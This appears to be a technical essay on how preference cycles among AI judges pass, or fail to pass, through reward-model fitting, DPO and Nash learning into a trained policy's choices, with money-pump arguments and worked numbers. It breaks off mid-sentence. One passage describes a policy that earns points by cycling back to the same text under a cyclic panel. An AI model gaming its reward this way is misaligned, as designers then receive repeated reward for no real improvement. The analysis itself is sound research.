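# Whether training on an incoherent aggregated reward gives a policy exploitable preference cycles

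## Incoherent rewards, money pumps and three possible outcomes of training

Developers often train AI systems on a reward that combines several judgements, such as the votes of several annotators, the verdicts of several AI judges (language models that score or compare outputs), or separate criteria like accuracy, brevity and safety. The system being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each situation. An evaluator is anything that scores or compares the policy's outputs, and an aggregated reward is a training signal that combines several evaluators or criteria. An aggregated reward can be incoherent even when each of its components is coherent. According to an old argument in decision theory, a trader can exploit anybody with incoherent preferences by selling them a series of swaps that leaves them where they began, minus the fees. Whether a policy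 trained on an incoherent reward can be exploited in the same way depends on what optimization does with the incoherence.

### Cycles and vetoes

Suppose three judges rank three answers to the same question. The first ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent on its own. But if the panel decides between each pair of answers by majority vote, it prefers A to B (first and third judges), B to C (first and second) and C to A (second and third). This is a preference cycle, and it violates transitivity, the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

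The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) draws out two consequences. The panel has no best answer, since for every candidate two of the three judges prefer another. The order of comparison can also decide the winner. If A and B are compared first and the winner then faces C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A win, and starting with A and C makes B win. Other voting rules have trouble here too. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always returns a ranking, it follows any preference that all voters share, it settles each pair by the votes on that pair alone, and no single voter can dictate the result.

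The evaluators that developers use do produce cycles. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports a three-way majority cycle in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of pooled AI-judge verdicts (34.69%). Separate criteria can also produce cycles, even without disagreement among people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions. This count is generous, because a subject counted as cyclic if even one triple of the six measures produced a cycle. A single AI judge can produce cycles too. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports them in up to 6.7% of samples for strong judges and attributes most of them to random error. The source of a cycle matters for training because asking a judge repeatedly tends to average out random error, whereas the three judges above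 will produce the same cycle however many times they vote.

Vetoes produce a different kind of incoherence. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on modelling agents as committees, describes a pizza committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms; the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Both members will agree to switch from either single-topping pizza to one with both toppings. But the first blocks any switch from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second blocks the switch back, so the committee leaves the two single-topping pizzas unranked. The same thing could happen in training if one evaluator could block any loss of thoroughness and another any loss of safety.

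The committee has a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom. This means that it prefers neither, and that a small improvement to either one wouldn't change that. An indifferent committee would choose the mushroom pizza if it came with a little extra cheese, but in this committee the pepperoni lover would still block the change. Philosophers call preferences with gaps incomplete. The committee's preferences are incomplete, but they contain no cycle.

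Vetoes also come in by way of attempts to avoid cycles. One can relax Arrow's demand for a full ranking and ask only that strict preferences be transitive, letting ties behave as they like. Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, each rule this lets in gives a veto to every member of some group. (In Gibbard's setting a blocked pair counts as a tie and not as a gap, but the blocking works the same way.)

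### What the evaluator prefers and what the policy picks

The standard way of training a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers first produce a model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between outputs and train a reward model on them, which gives each output a single numerical score. Finally they let the policy generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is to maximize

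expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where the reference policy is normally the model as it stood before this last step. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one gives the optimizer more room to chase reward.

As Lambert points out, this setup is usually a single step. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so ordinary RLHF contains nothing like a series of offers in which what the policy accepts now determines what it can trade later. Longer training episodes, with several turns of conversation or several actions by an agent, can contain such a series.

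The evaluator's preference between two answers is separate from the policy's. The evaluator prefers the answer it ranks higher, while the policy prefers the one it picks more often when offered both. Ordinary training changes the policy through the evaluator's ranking without testing what the policy would pick, because nobody gives it a menu (the set of options available for a choice on one occasion). Suppose training on the three-judge panel leaves a policy that writes A, B and C a third of the time each. If a user pasted in A and B and asked which to send, the policy might still pick A, as the majority would, pick B, or choose at random. Incoherence in the evaluator therefore does not by definition imply incoherence in the policy, which has to be checked by looking at the policy's choices.

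There is also a definite place where the link can break. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. In such a model the log-odds of a preference equal that difference, so going round a loop the differences cancel:

(score A − score B) + (score B − score C) + (score C − score A) = 0

Each majority among the three judges is two to one, so each step of the cycle contributes log 2 and the sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08. No assignment of scores can reproduce that sum. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general result that a non-zero cycle sum rules out every scalar reward. If a scalar reward model sits between the judges and the policy, the cycle is therefore gone from the signal before optimization starts. Removing the separate reward model does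 not necessarily restore the cycle. Direct Preference Optimization, the best-known method for training a policy directly on comparisons, also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and it computes each output's score from the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference policy. The cycle can stay in the signal when a method rewards the policy for winning comparisons and never reduces them to one score per output.

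Cyclic preferences in a policy also don't imply that its training reward was incoherent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offered seven open-weight language models pairs of options and found cycles that sampling noise around one ranking could not explain. They suggest that the models absorbed several consistent orderings from pre-training text by millions of authors and from the pooled feedback of many annotators. Mixed sources like these could plausibly produce a cyclic policy. But they studied finished models and did not vary the reward, so the cycles could come from pre-training alone.

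### The money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that a chooser accepts one after another, ending up with what it started with minus the fees it paid. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the classic example of a chooser with cyclic preferences. An academic in 1955 has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it is more prestigious for only a little less money, and A to B for the same reason as B to C. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, and the academic pays to switch from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean offers C again.

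The dean's scheme works only under certain conditions. First, the menus must be small. At each step the academic chooses between the current contract and one other. If all three contracts were offered at once, the pairwise preferences would not determine a choice, since each contract is beaten by another, and the academic would need an extra rule. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. Applied to A, B, C and A minus the fee, the rule excludes only A minus the fee, because A beats it and everything it beats, so someone who chooses once from the full menu by this rule loses nothing.

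The offers also have to come in sequence, with each purchase carried over to the next round, and the fee must be too small to reverse a preference. The academic must prefer A less $20 to B, not merely A to B. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires some such fee to exist whenever there is a strict preference, because one always prefers a thing by some margin. A short essay, *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, denies this on the grounds that payments cannot be made arbitrarily small. Even a lottery ticket worth a fraction of a cent needs a physical process with a low enough probability. A chooser whose preferences are weaker than the smallest possible fee would keep trading round the cycle for free but would never pay to do so. The essay concedes that such a chooser is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one. The point matters more in practice for a trained policy, which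 may well pick A over B 55% of the time but less than half the time when A costs a cent more.

Finally, the dean relies on the academic not thinking ahead. Philosophers call it myopic choice when somebody treats each decision as if it were the only one they will ever make. Having a plan is not enough to avoid being exploited, because somebody who settles on B as an acceptable final result and makes the first two swaps to get there will still accept the third, unless they considered beforehand what they would do at that point.

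### Foresight, resolve and planning

The dean's scheme fails if the academic knows the whole sequence in advance and reasons backwards. In Gustafsson's simplified version, only the last swap costs money. At that step, the academic would pay the fee to exchange B for A. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending with A less the fee. The academic prefers C to that, so will refuse the second swap. Accepting the first swap then means ending with C, which the academic prefers to A. The academic therefore makes the first swap, which is free, and keeps C.

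Gustafsson answers with another sequence, the Upfront Money Pump. The chooser holds A and can first pay a small fee to keep A and end the sequence. A chooser who refuses is offered B in exchange for A, and one who refuses that is offered C in exchange for A. The chooser again reasons by backward induction. At the last offer the chooser would take C over A, so the second offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and the chooser would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less the fee, and the chooser pays, even though refusing every offer would have kept A for free. A known weakness of backward induction is that it seems to require trust in one's own good sense even after one has made a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this because the recommended choice comes first and ends the sequence.

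A myopic chooser pays nothing in this second trap. It compares A with each option in turn, refusing A minus the fee, refusing B and accepting C. The trader therefore has to fit the sequence to how far ahead the chooser looks. An experimenter who tests a trained policy with only the dean's sequence could easily record a cyclic policy as safe because the policy looks a few steps ahead.

The other standard objection is that a resolute chooser could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then simply refuse. Gustafsson separates six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all:

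- One can follow the plan against one's own preference at the moment of choice, which he thinks plainly irrational.
- One can change one's preferences to fit the plan, but then "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because the original preferences had to go.
- One can become unable to deviate. That adds an option the original problem did not contain, and a trader could make the option too expensive to take.
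- One can have a second-order preference for steadfastness, but anything the chooser cares about belongs among its overall preferences already.
- One can count "A, having stuck to the plan" as a different outcome from plain A. He replies that caring about a past plan for its own sake is unreasonable, and that caring about having been pumped is caring about a sunk cost.
- One can stick to the plan only where one does not prefer to deviate, which gives no protection in the Upfront Money Pump because there the cyclic chooser does prefer to deviate.

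These replies are about what is rational. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and that it is irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet a money pump. A developer, however, mainly needs to know whether a trained policy will be exploited in practice. If the policy refuses every swap, nobody will drain its money, and it makes no difference to the developer whether the refusals count as rational. Developers can use Gustafsson's argument to choose which sequences of swaps to test, but not to predict how a given policy will respond.

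A related difficulty is that an agent that plans ahead need not always move to a momentary state it prefers to its current one, although people often assume it will. It may go from A to a worse state B because B is the only way to reach a much better C. Nor will it necessarily follow a cycle of preferences. If it cares about money, "A with $60 less" is a different state from "A", and it can see from the start that going around the cycle would leave it worse off than staying put. It is unclear what it should do instead, since cyclic preferences do not single out a best place to stop. If it does not care about money, it loses nothing it cares about by returning to A. Similarly, a person who pays to move south every winter and north every summer is not being exploited.

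The money pump works again when the chooser cares only about what they end up holding, not the trades that led there, and cannot foresee the offers. Someone who holds a voucher for A, prefers C to A, and knows of no further trades has good reason to pay a little to swap it for a voucher for C. An agent that buys things for a user is often in that position.

### Three outcomes, and who pays for them

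Training on an incoherent reward can end in inheritance, in arbitrary tie-breaking or in pressure toward coherence. Each predicts different behaviour.

A policy inherits the evaluator's cycle if its own choices cycle in the same direction. It picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time and regardless of the order or wording of the options. The most convincing evidence would be a pair of training runs that differ only in the direction of the evaluator's cycle and produce policies that cycle in opposite directions. Lost fees alone are weak evidence, because a policy that accepts offers at random half the time will also go round the loop and pay, even though it has no preferences. Making the offers in reverse order can distinguish the two, since a cyclic policy should mostly refuse them and a random one will accept them as often as before.

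Under arbitrary tie-breaking, each trained policy settles on one answer or one consistent ranking, but nothing in the evaluator favours that result over the alternatives. The result depends on the random seed, the order of the comparisons, how often each pair occurred, or the starting model. For example, if the reward model gives A, B and C the same score and the policy can write nothing else, expected reward is the same whatever the policy does. Only the KL penalty is left, so the policy keeps the proportions it had before. Arbitrary tie-breaking can be recognised when each run is consistent but different runs disagree, or when runs agree but their answer changes with an irrelevant detail such as the comparison order. The training procedure affects the result in the same way as the choice of agenda in the three-judge panel. Gaps in the evaluator's preferences can have the same effect, because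 when neither option is preferred, the choice must depend on something else.

A stronger claim is that training creates pressure toward coherence, meaning that optimization itself makes the policy's choices more consistent because inconsistency reduces reward. If so, cycles should become rarer as training goes on, across seeds and on options the policy never saw in training. The effect should also vanish in a matched run where inconsistency doesn't reduce reward. Without that comparison, it is hard to distinguish this pressure from the effect of using a scalar reward, which ranks the training answers consistently whether or not cycles are ever penalized. Whether optimization favours coherence in general is disputed.

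In the dean's story, the person who makes the choices also bears the loss. A policy has no money of its own, so if it accepts a cycle of bad swaps while booking travel or trading on someone's behalf, its owner bears the loss. The designer can also lose when a policy exploits the evaluator's cyclic preferences. Suppose the three-judge panel awards one point for every revision it prefers to the previous draft. A policy can then submit A, replace it with C, replace C with B, and replace B with A, collecting three points per cycle for returning the same text. This policy may be coherent, since everything it does follows from preferring more points to fewer.

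## A single score fitted to cyclic votes

In the standard RLHF pipeline, the judges' votes affect the policy only through a reward model. The three-judge panel is a small enough case to work out by hand what this does to a cycle. Its majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

### Fitting the scores and training on them

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a score r and turns differences between scores into probabilities:

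P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A difference of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive difference gives a probability near one. Developers fit the scores to recorded votes by minimizing

loss = average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

The second step trains the policy to maximize expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy). If the optimizer finds the exact maximum, the result has a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

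policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing the score by β, which is usually small, magnifies small differences in score. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

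### Why one score cannot express a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give a higher score to the answer a majority prefers in each pair. The size of the gap doesn't matter. They prove that, if there are no ties, such scores exist for a set of answers to a prompt exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without ties or cycles, the majority preferences rank the answers, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will represent it. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle.

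The Bradley-Terry model asks for more than this, because the gaps between scores must also reproduce the vote shares. Once two of the three shares are fixed, the third follows. If p is the share preferring A to B and q the share preferring B to C, then, by a formula in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021),

P(A preferred to C) = pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q)

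With p and q both at 2/3, the model requires 4/5 of the votes to favour A over C, but only 1/3 of the panel's votes do.

The cycle sum tests this stricter requirement. It must be zero for every triple, and on the panel it is 3 log 2. Votes can fail this test without being cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by two to one. The scores 3, 2 and 1 agree with every majority, so Liu and colleagues would count these preferences as representable. But the cycle sum is log 2 + log 2 − log 2 = log 2, so no Bradley-Terry scores match the vote shares.

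How often cycles occur depends heavily on the assumptions made about the voters. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also prove that, if at least three labelers rank n answers independently and at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This still holds if some answers are better liked than others, within fixed bounds. But the result concerns large sets of answers, and one cycle among thousands of possible answers may never matter to a pipeline that compares only a few of them. Real labelers also often agree for reasons that independent random draws leave out.

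How a developer builds the dataset can also rule out cycles. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the data always fit a Bradley-Terry model if, for each prompt, the winning answer is sampled from a "good" generator and the losing answer is sampled independently from a "bad" one. Such data are consistent because of how they were built, so their consistency is not evidence of what a panel of judges would have said.

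### Equal comparisons give equal scores

No set of scores fits the panel's votes exactly, so training can only find an approximate fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors, one for each pair of answers. Each error is the KL divergence between the actual vote share and the share the model predicts, and its weight is how often that pair appears in the data. If the votes do fit a Bradley-Terry model, all the errors can be zero at once, so the weights make no difference given enough data. With a cycle, some error has to remain, and the weights determine how it is distributed across the pairs.

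Take first the case where all three pairs appear equally often. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Writing a, b and c for the scores, the condition for A is

σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

and the conditions for B and C look the same. Equal scores satisfy all three, because every σ is then one half. The loss is convex, so there is no other solution apart from adding a constant to all the scores.

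*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that follows from an overall ranking and a part that only runs in cycles. The panel's preferences are entirely cyclic, so the fitted scores are all equal and the policy stays exactly at its reference, whatever the value of β.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* puts a lower bound on how much predictive accuracy a cycle costs. The bound applies to any scores that are no more confident about a pair than the voters are:

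excess loss ≥ (1/18) × average over triples of [κ × (cycle sum)²]

Here κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the triple's three pairs, so a lopsided vote on any pair lowers the triple's weight. On the panel, κ is 2/9 and the squared cycle sum is about 4.32. The average runs over triples drawn with replacement, 2/9 of which contain all three answers, so the bound comes to about 0.012. The actual excess loss, counting pairs in the same way, is about 0.038, so the bound holds but is only about a third of the actual loss. Both numbers measure how badly the scores predict votes, not any loss to the policy or its owner.

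### Comparing one pair more often

Now suppose that the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The judges and their votes are the same as before. The conditions for A and C become

2σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3

σ(c − a) + σ(c − b) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

The condition for C puts its score exactly halfway between the other two. Setting c = 0 therefore gives b = −a, and the condition for A reduces to

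2σ(2a) + σ(a) = 5/3

For small t, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. The left side is then about 3/2 + 5a/4, which gives a ≈ 0.133, and solving numerically gives 0.134. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the closed form turns these scores into the following policy:

| Answer | Score | exp(score / 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.134 | 3.82 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| B | −0.134 | 0.26 | 5% |

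By symmetry, doubling the B-C comparisons would have put B on top, and doubling the C-A comparisons would have done the same for C. Fitting a single score removes the cycle before the policy receives any reward, and the sampling of comparisons determines which answer scores highest. Among the possible results of training on an incoherent reward, this is arbitrary tie-breaking. Two runs on the same dataset would produce the same ranking, even though the judges never expressed it.

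The fitted ranking puts A above C and C above B, which contradicts two of the panel's three majorities. Ranking the answers A, B, C would have contradicted only one. The Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's total wins rather than satisfying as many majorities as possible, and C lands in the middle because it beats A as often as it loses to B.

A much smaller imbalance can be enough if the KL penalty is weak. If A-B comparisons are 10% more common than the others, A's score is about 0.02. The policy then writes A about 40% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 88% of the time at β = 0.01.

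Direct Preference Optimization gives the same result in this example, because it fits the same loss with β × log(policy / reference) in place of the score. If the policy can represent any probabilities over the three answers, the best fit is again 75%, 20% and 5%.

### Where unequal frequencies come from

With three fixed answers, a developer can easily avoid this by comparing every pair equally often. In practice, though, a language model usually writes the answers that the judges compare, so how often each pair is compared depends on how often the model writes each answer. If a model writes A and B each twice as often as C, and the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently, the result is the same two-to-one imbalance as above.

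Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against answers drawn from the sampling model, and if the preferences do not fit a Bradley-Terry model, changing the sampling model can change the scores. Halpern and colleagues connect the result to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. When the model writes C less often, A has an average win rate of about 53%, C has 50% and B has 47%, which matches the order of the fitted scores. A ranks first because it faces B, which it beats, more often than C, which beats it.

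So making one answer more common can raise the score of a different answer. Suppose the model instead writes C twice as often as A or B. B then scores highest because it beats C, and at β = 0.1 the policy writes B about 82% of the time. Paraphrases can cause the same shift. If C is easy to reword and the sample contains two versions of it, C's share of the comparisons grows even though nobody's opinion has changed.

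Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for this sensitivity to near-duplicates, which is to give answers from crowded regions less weight in the loss. On the panel, this weighting could restore the tie by making two versions of C count as one answer. But somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates, and when the votes form a cycle, that decision can determine the winner.

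Other ordinary choices in data collection also affect the fitted reward. In best-of-N sampling, which is common, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer selects the best for a comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) treats the fitted reward as a product of that procedure and analyses how the pattern of comparisons changes with N. Some developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do this. For the panel, it makes every two-to-one win look unanimous. The scores still tie if all pairs appear equally often. If the A-B pair appears twice as often as the others, using majority verdicts instead of individual votes raises A's score from 0.13 to 0.42 and its share of the policy from 75% to over 98%.

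The mix of voters can change the result just as easily. Munos and colleagues construct a population of three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form the same two-thirds cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, one answer scores marginally higher, and a policy trained without a KL penalty writes only that answer. If the same type is slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to another answer. The result here does at least depend on what people want, but a tiny difference between populations changes the policy completely.

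Imbalance also matters without a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and three labelers rank them C, A, B. C is the majority winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit gives A the highest score when every pair is compared equally often, because A beats B unanimously and so has a higher average win rate than C. In a cycle there is no majority winner, which makes it harder to say that any particular result is a mistake.

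### Reward models that cannot tell answers apart

So far each answer has had its own freely adjustable score. A real reward model computes scores from an internal representation of the text, so answers with similar representations get similar scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates the loss this causes from the loss due to cycles. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish A from C, and that A beats B in two thirds of their comparisons while C beats B in one third. If the two pairs are compared equally often, these rates average to one half, and the model gives all three answers the same score, even though clear majorities of the judges preferred A to B and B to C.

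A more detailed representation keeps A and C apart, but it also exposes the cycle, which no score can fit. The paper tests this trade-off on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from merging items fell and the loss from inconsistency rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The experiments measured how well scores fit votes, but didn't test what a policy trained on those scores would choose.

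Sharing parameters between answers can cause worse errors than a broken tie. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The figures for the panel therefore describe an ideal case in which each answer's score can be set independently, data are unlimited and optimization is exact. In a real pipeline, other factors also affect how a cycle is resolved, and they may be harder to trace than how often each pair is compared.

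### What a consistent score leaves open

The argument also assumes that each answer has a fixed score, so it does not cover methods that train on the comparisons as a game or recompute win rates within each batch of outputs. Even for an ordinary reward model, it applies to only one prompt at a time. The score is r(x, y), where x is the prompt and the rest of the context and y is the answer, and the score differences around a loop cancel only if x stays the same.

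This matters for money pumps because each offer is a new prompt. Suppose a policy is trained on three separate questions: whether to choose A or B, B or C, and C or A. The reward is 1 for naming the option the panel prefers and 0 for naming the other. The scores are consistent within each question, but a policy that maximizes them chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so it learns the whole cycle from a scalar reward. The preferences don't cancel out, because naming A is scored separately in the first and third questions.

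For the same reason, the probabilities in the table do not determine which answer the policy will pick if a user shows it A and C and asks which is better. That question is a different prompt, and training on the original prompt never rewarded or penalized a reply to it.

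## Training on cyclic comparisons as a game

To preserve a cycle in training, a developer has to give up scoring each answer with a single number. Munos and colleagues proposed a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. These probabilities don't have to come from scores, so the preference model can represent the three-judge panel's cycle exactly: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

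### Two policies and one preference model

Training then becomes a contest. Two policies answer the same prompt, neither seeing what the other has written, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer beats the other's. Averaging over everything the two policies might write gives P(π beats π′), and the objective is

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

So the developer wants the policy that does best against whichever opponent is worst for it. The two payoffs add to one and both sides have the same options, so the best policy gets at least one half against every opponent. When both sides use it, neither can gain by switching policies alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

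In practice the developer trains one policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The reward is the probability of beating the opponent's answer. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game, whereas some simpler update rules can circle the equilibrium without converging.

A game with the numbers 1 to 9, where the higher number always wins, illustrates how cycles can arise. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine equally likely pairings, because 9 beats all three of the second policy's numbers while 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. The second likewise beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This is the old puzzle of non-transitive dice. The numbers themselves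 are perfectly ranked, so the cycle exists only while the choice of policies is restricted. A player who had to use one of these three could do no better than choose among them at random, but a player who could use any policy would pick 9 every time.

The same nine numbers also produce a cycle that remains when every policy is available. Suppose three people use these numbers to mark three answers. The first answer gets 2, 4 and 9 from the three people in turn, the second gets 1, 6 and 8, and the third gets 3, 5 and 7. Each person now compares only their own marks, which gives the same rankings as the three-judge panel.

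### The equilibrium of a three-way cycle

To find the panel's equilibrium, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The chance that each answer beats this policy is

A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6

B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6

C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6

At equilibrium, no answer can have a better than even chance of beating the policy, because the opponent could then write that answer and win more than half the time. This requires b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, which is possible only if all three are equal, so the only equilibrium is to write each answer a third of the time. A KL penalty doesn't change this equilibrium if the reference policy is also uniform.

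Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that Nash learning without a KL penalty implements a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which they credit to Fishburn (1984). The rule chooses a winner by lottery, with the odds set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, an equilibrium in which the policy always writes the same answer exists exactly when there is a majority winner, an answer that beats every other one by majority. Without a majority winner, whichever answer the policy always writes is beaten by some other answer, and the opponent can write that one and win more than half the time. Mixing only two answers doesn't work either, since one of the two beats the other and the policy would do better to drop the loser. So without a majority winner, the policy must spread its probability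 over at least three answers.

A cycle alone does not force the equilibrium policy to mix answers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 51% to 53%. The equilibrium policy always writes the fourth answer, and the cycle among the other three has no effect on it.

An evaluator that represents cycles badly could miss an answer that beats all the others. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse an existing design that assigns each answer a vector and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. In two dimensions, the design can represent a cycle of three answers as vectors spaced evenly round a circle, but no other vector in that plane beats all three. Representing a fourth answer that does so takes more dimensions, and Huang and colleagues show that for any fixed number of dimensions,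 there is some cycle for which the design cannot represent an answer that beats every member. They fix this by adding an ordinary score alongside the vectors. Without something like that score, a policy could end up mixing among three answers when the majority prefers a fourth to each of them.

How often a majority winner exists depends on the labelers. Liu and colleagues show that if labelers are independent, the same assumption that makes a cycle almost certain among many answers, the probability of a majority winner goes to zero as the number of answers n grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly as 1/√n. The probability of having no cycle falls much faster, at an exponential rate, so over a wide range of n, cycles are common and a single answer still wins.

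### Is the mixture arbitrary?

Munos and colleagues think randomizing can represent a population's preferences as well as break ties. In their example, the population has three types of people, each with a reason to favour a different answer. A policy that writes all three answers in nearly equal proportions represents this population better, in their view, than one that always writes the same answer. Liu and colleagues likewise describe mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences.

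There are two reasons not to call the mixture arbitrary. First, it changes smoothly with the population. If one of the three types becomes a percentage point rarer, one answer loses a point of probability and the other two gain half a point each. The same change can make a policy trained on fitted scores switch entirely from one answer to another. Second, the mixture doesn't depend on how often the developer compared each pair, as long as there is enough data to learn every preference accurately. Two ideal runs of Nash learning should therefore agree on the proportions, even though each answer is a random draw.

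Some people object to the draw itself. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) argue in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that built-in randomness can be undesirable where an application needs consistency and reliability. A user who asks once gets one answer, and two of the panel's three judges would have preferred a different one.

Whether the mixture faithfully records disagreement is a separate matter, and here I think its defenders claim too much.

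 The record vanishes as soon as there is a majority winner. Kim and colleagues point out that with two answers and a majority of barely more than half, the policy writes the majority's answer every time. Even within a cycle the proportions can be strange. Pásztor and colleagues give the equilibrium for any population made up of the panel's three types:

P(A) = 1 − 2 × (share ranking C, A, B)

P(B) = 1 − 2 × (share ranking A, B, C)

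P(C) = 1 − 2 × (share ranking B, C, A)

This holds when each share is below one half. For example, if 48% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two types make up 26% each, B and C are each the first choice of 26%. But the policy writes C 48% of the time and B only 4%.

An answer can also lose probability when it gains support. If all three majorities are 60%, the policy writes each answer a third of the time. If A's majority over B then rises to 70%, A's probability falls to a quarter and C's rises to a half, because C beats A, which has become more useful against B. Kim and colleagues list this kind of failure among the known defects of maximal lotteries.

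A developer might prefer a policy that gives each answer as often as people rank it first. But pairwise votes don't always reveal how many people rank each answer first. If half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied and nobody ranks B first. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair is also tied, but a third of people rank B first. The mixture therefore depends on the sizes of the majorities, and only loosely reflects how many people rank each answer first.

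A real network may not keep the mixture. Pásztor and colleagues sampled up to five answers per prompt from several versions of a small language model and compared each version's best answers. The Nash-trained version's advantage over the original model became negligible as the number of samples grew. This would be expected if training had narrowed the range of its answers, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

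### Choosing from a menu of two

Throughout Nash learning, the preference model compares pairs of answers, but the policy receives only a prompt and can write any answer. A money pump, by contrast, offers the policy only two options at a time.

Suppose the developer trains on such offers directly. Each prompt names two of the panel's answers, the policy picks one, and the preference model compares its pick with the opponent's. Every menu is now a separate game. Two untied options always include a majority winner, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem the equilibrium on each menu is to pick that winner every time:

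| Menu | Equilibrium without a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | each a third of the time |
| {A, B} | always A |
| {B, C} | always B |
| {C, A} | always C |

The votes are the same in every row, so whether the policy inherits the panel's cycle depends on the menus used in training. A policy that is given its menu as input and trained on pairs copies the cycle completely, while one trained only on the full menu learns to randomize among the options and gets no training on pairs.

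A KL penalty softens this without removing it. The best response to a fixed opponent has the same form as before, with the chance of winning in place of the score:

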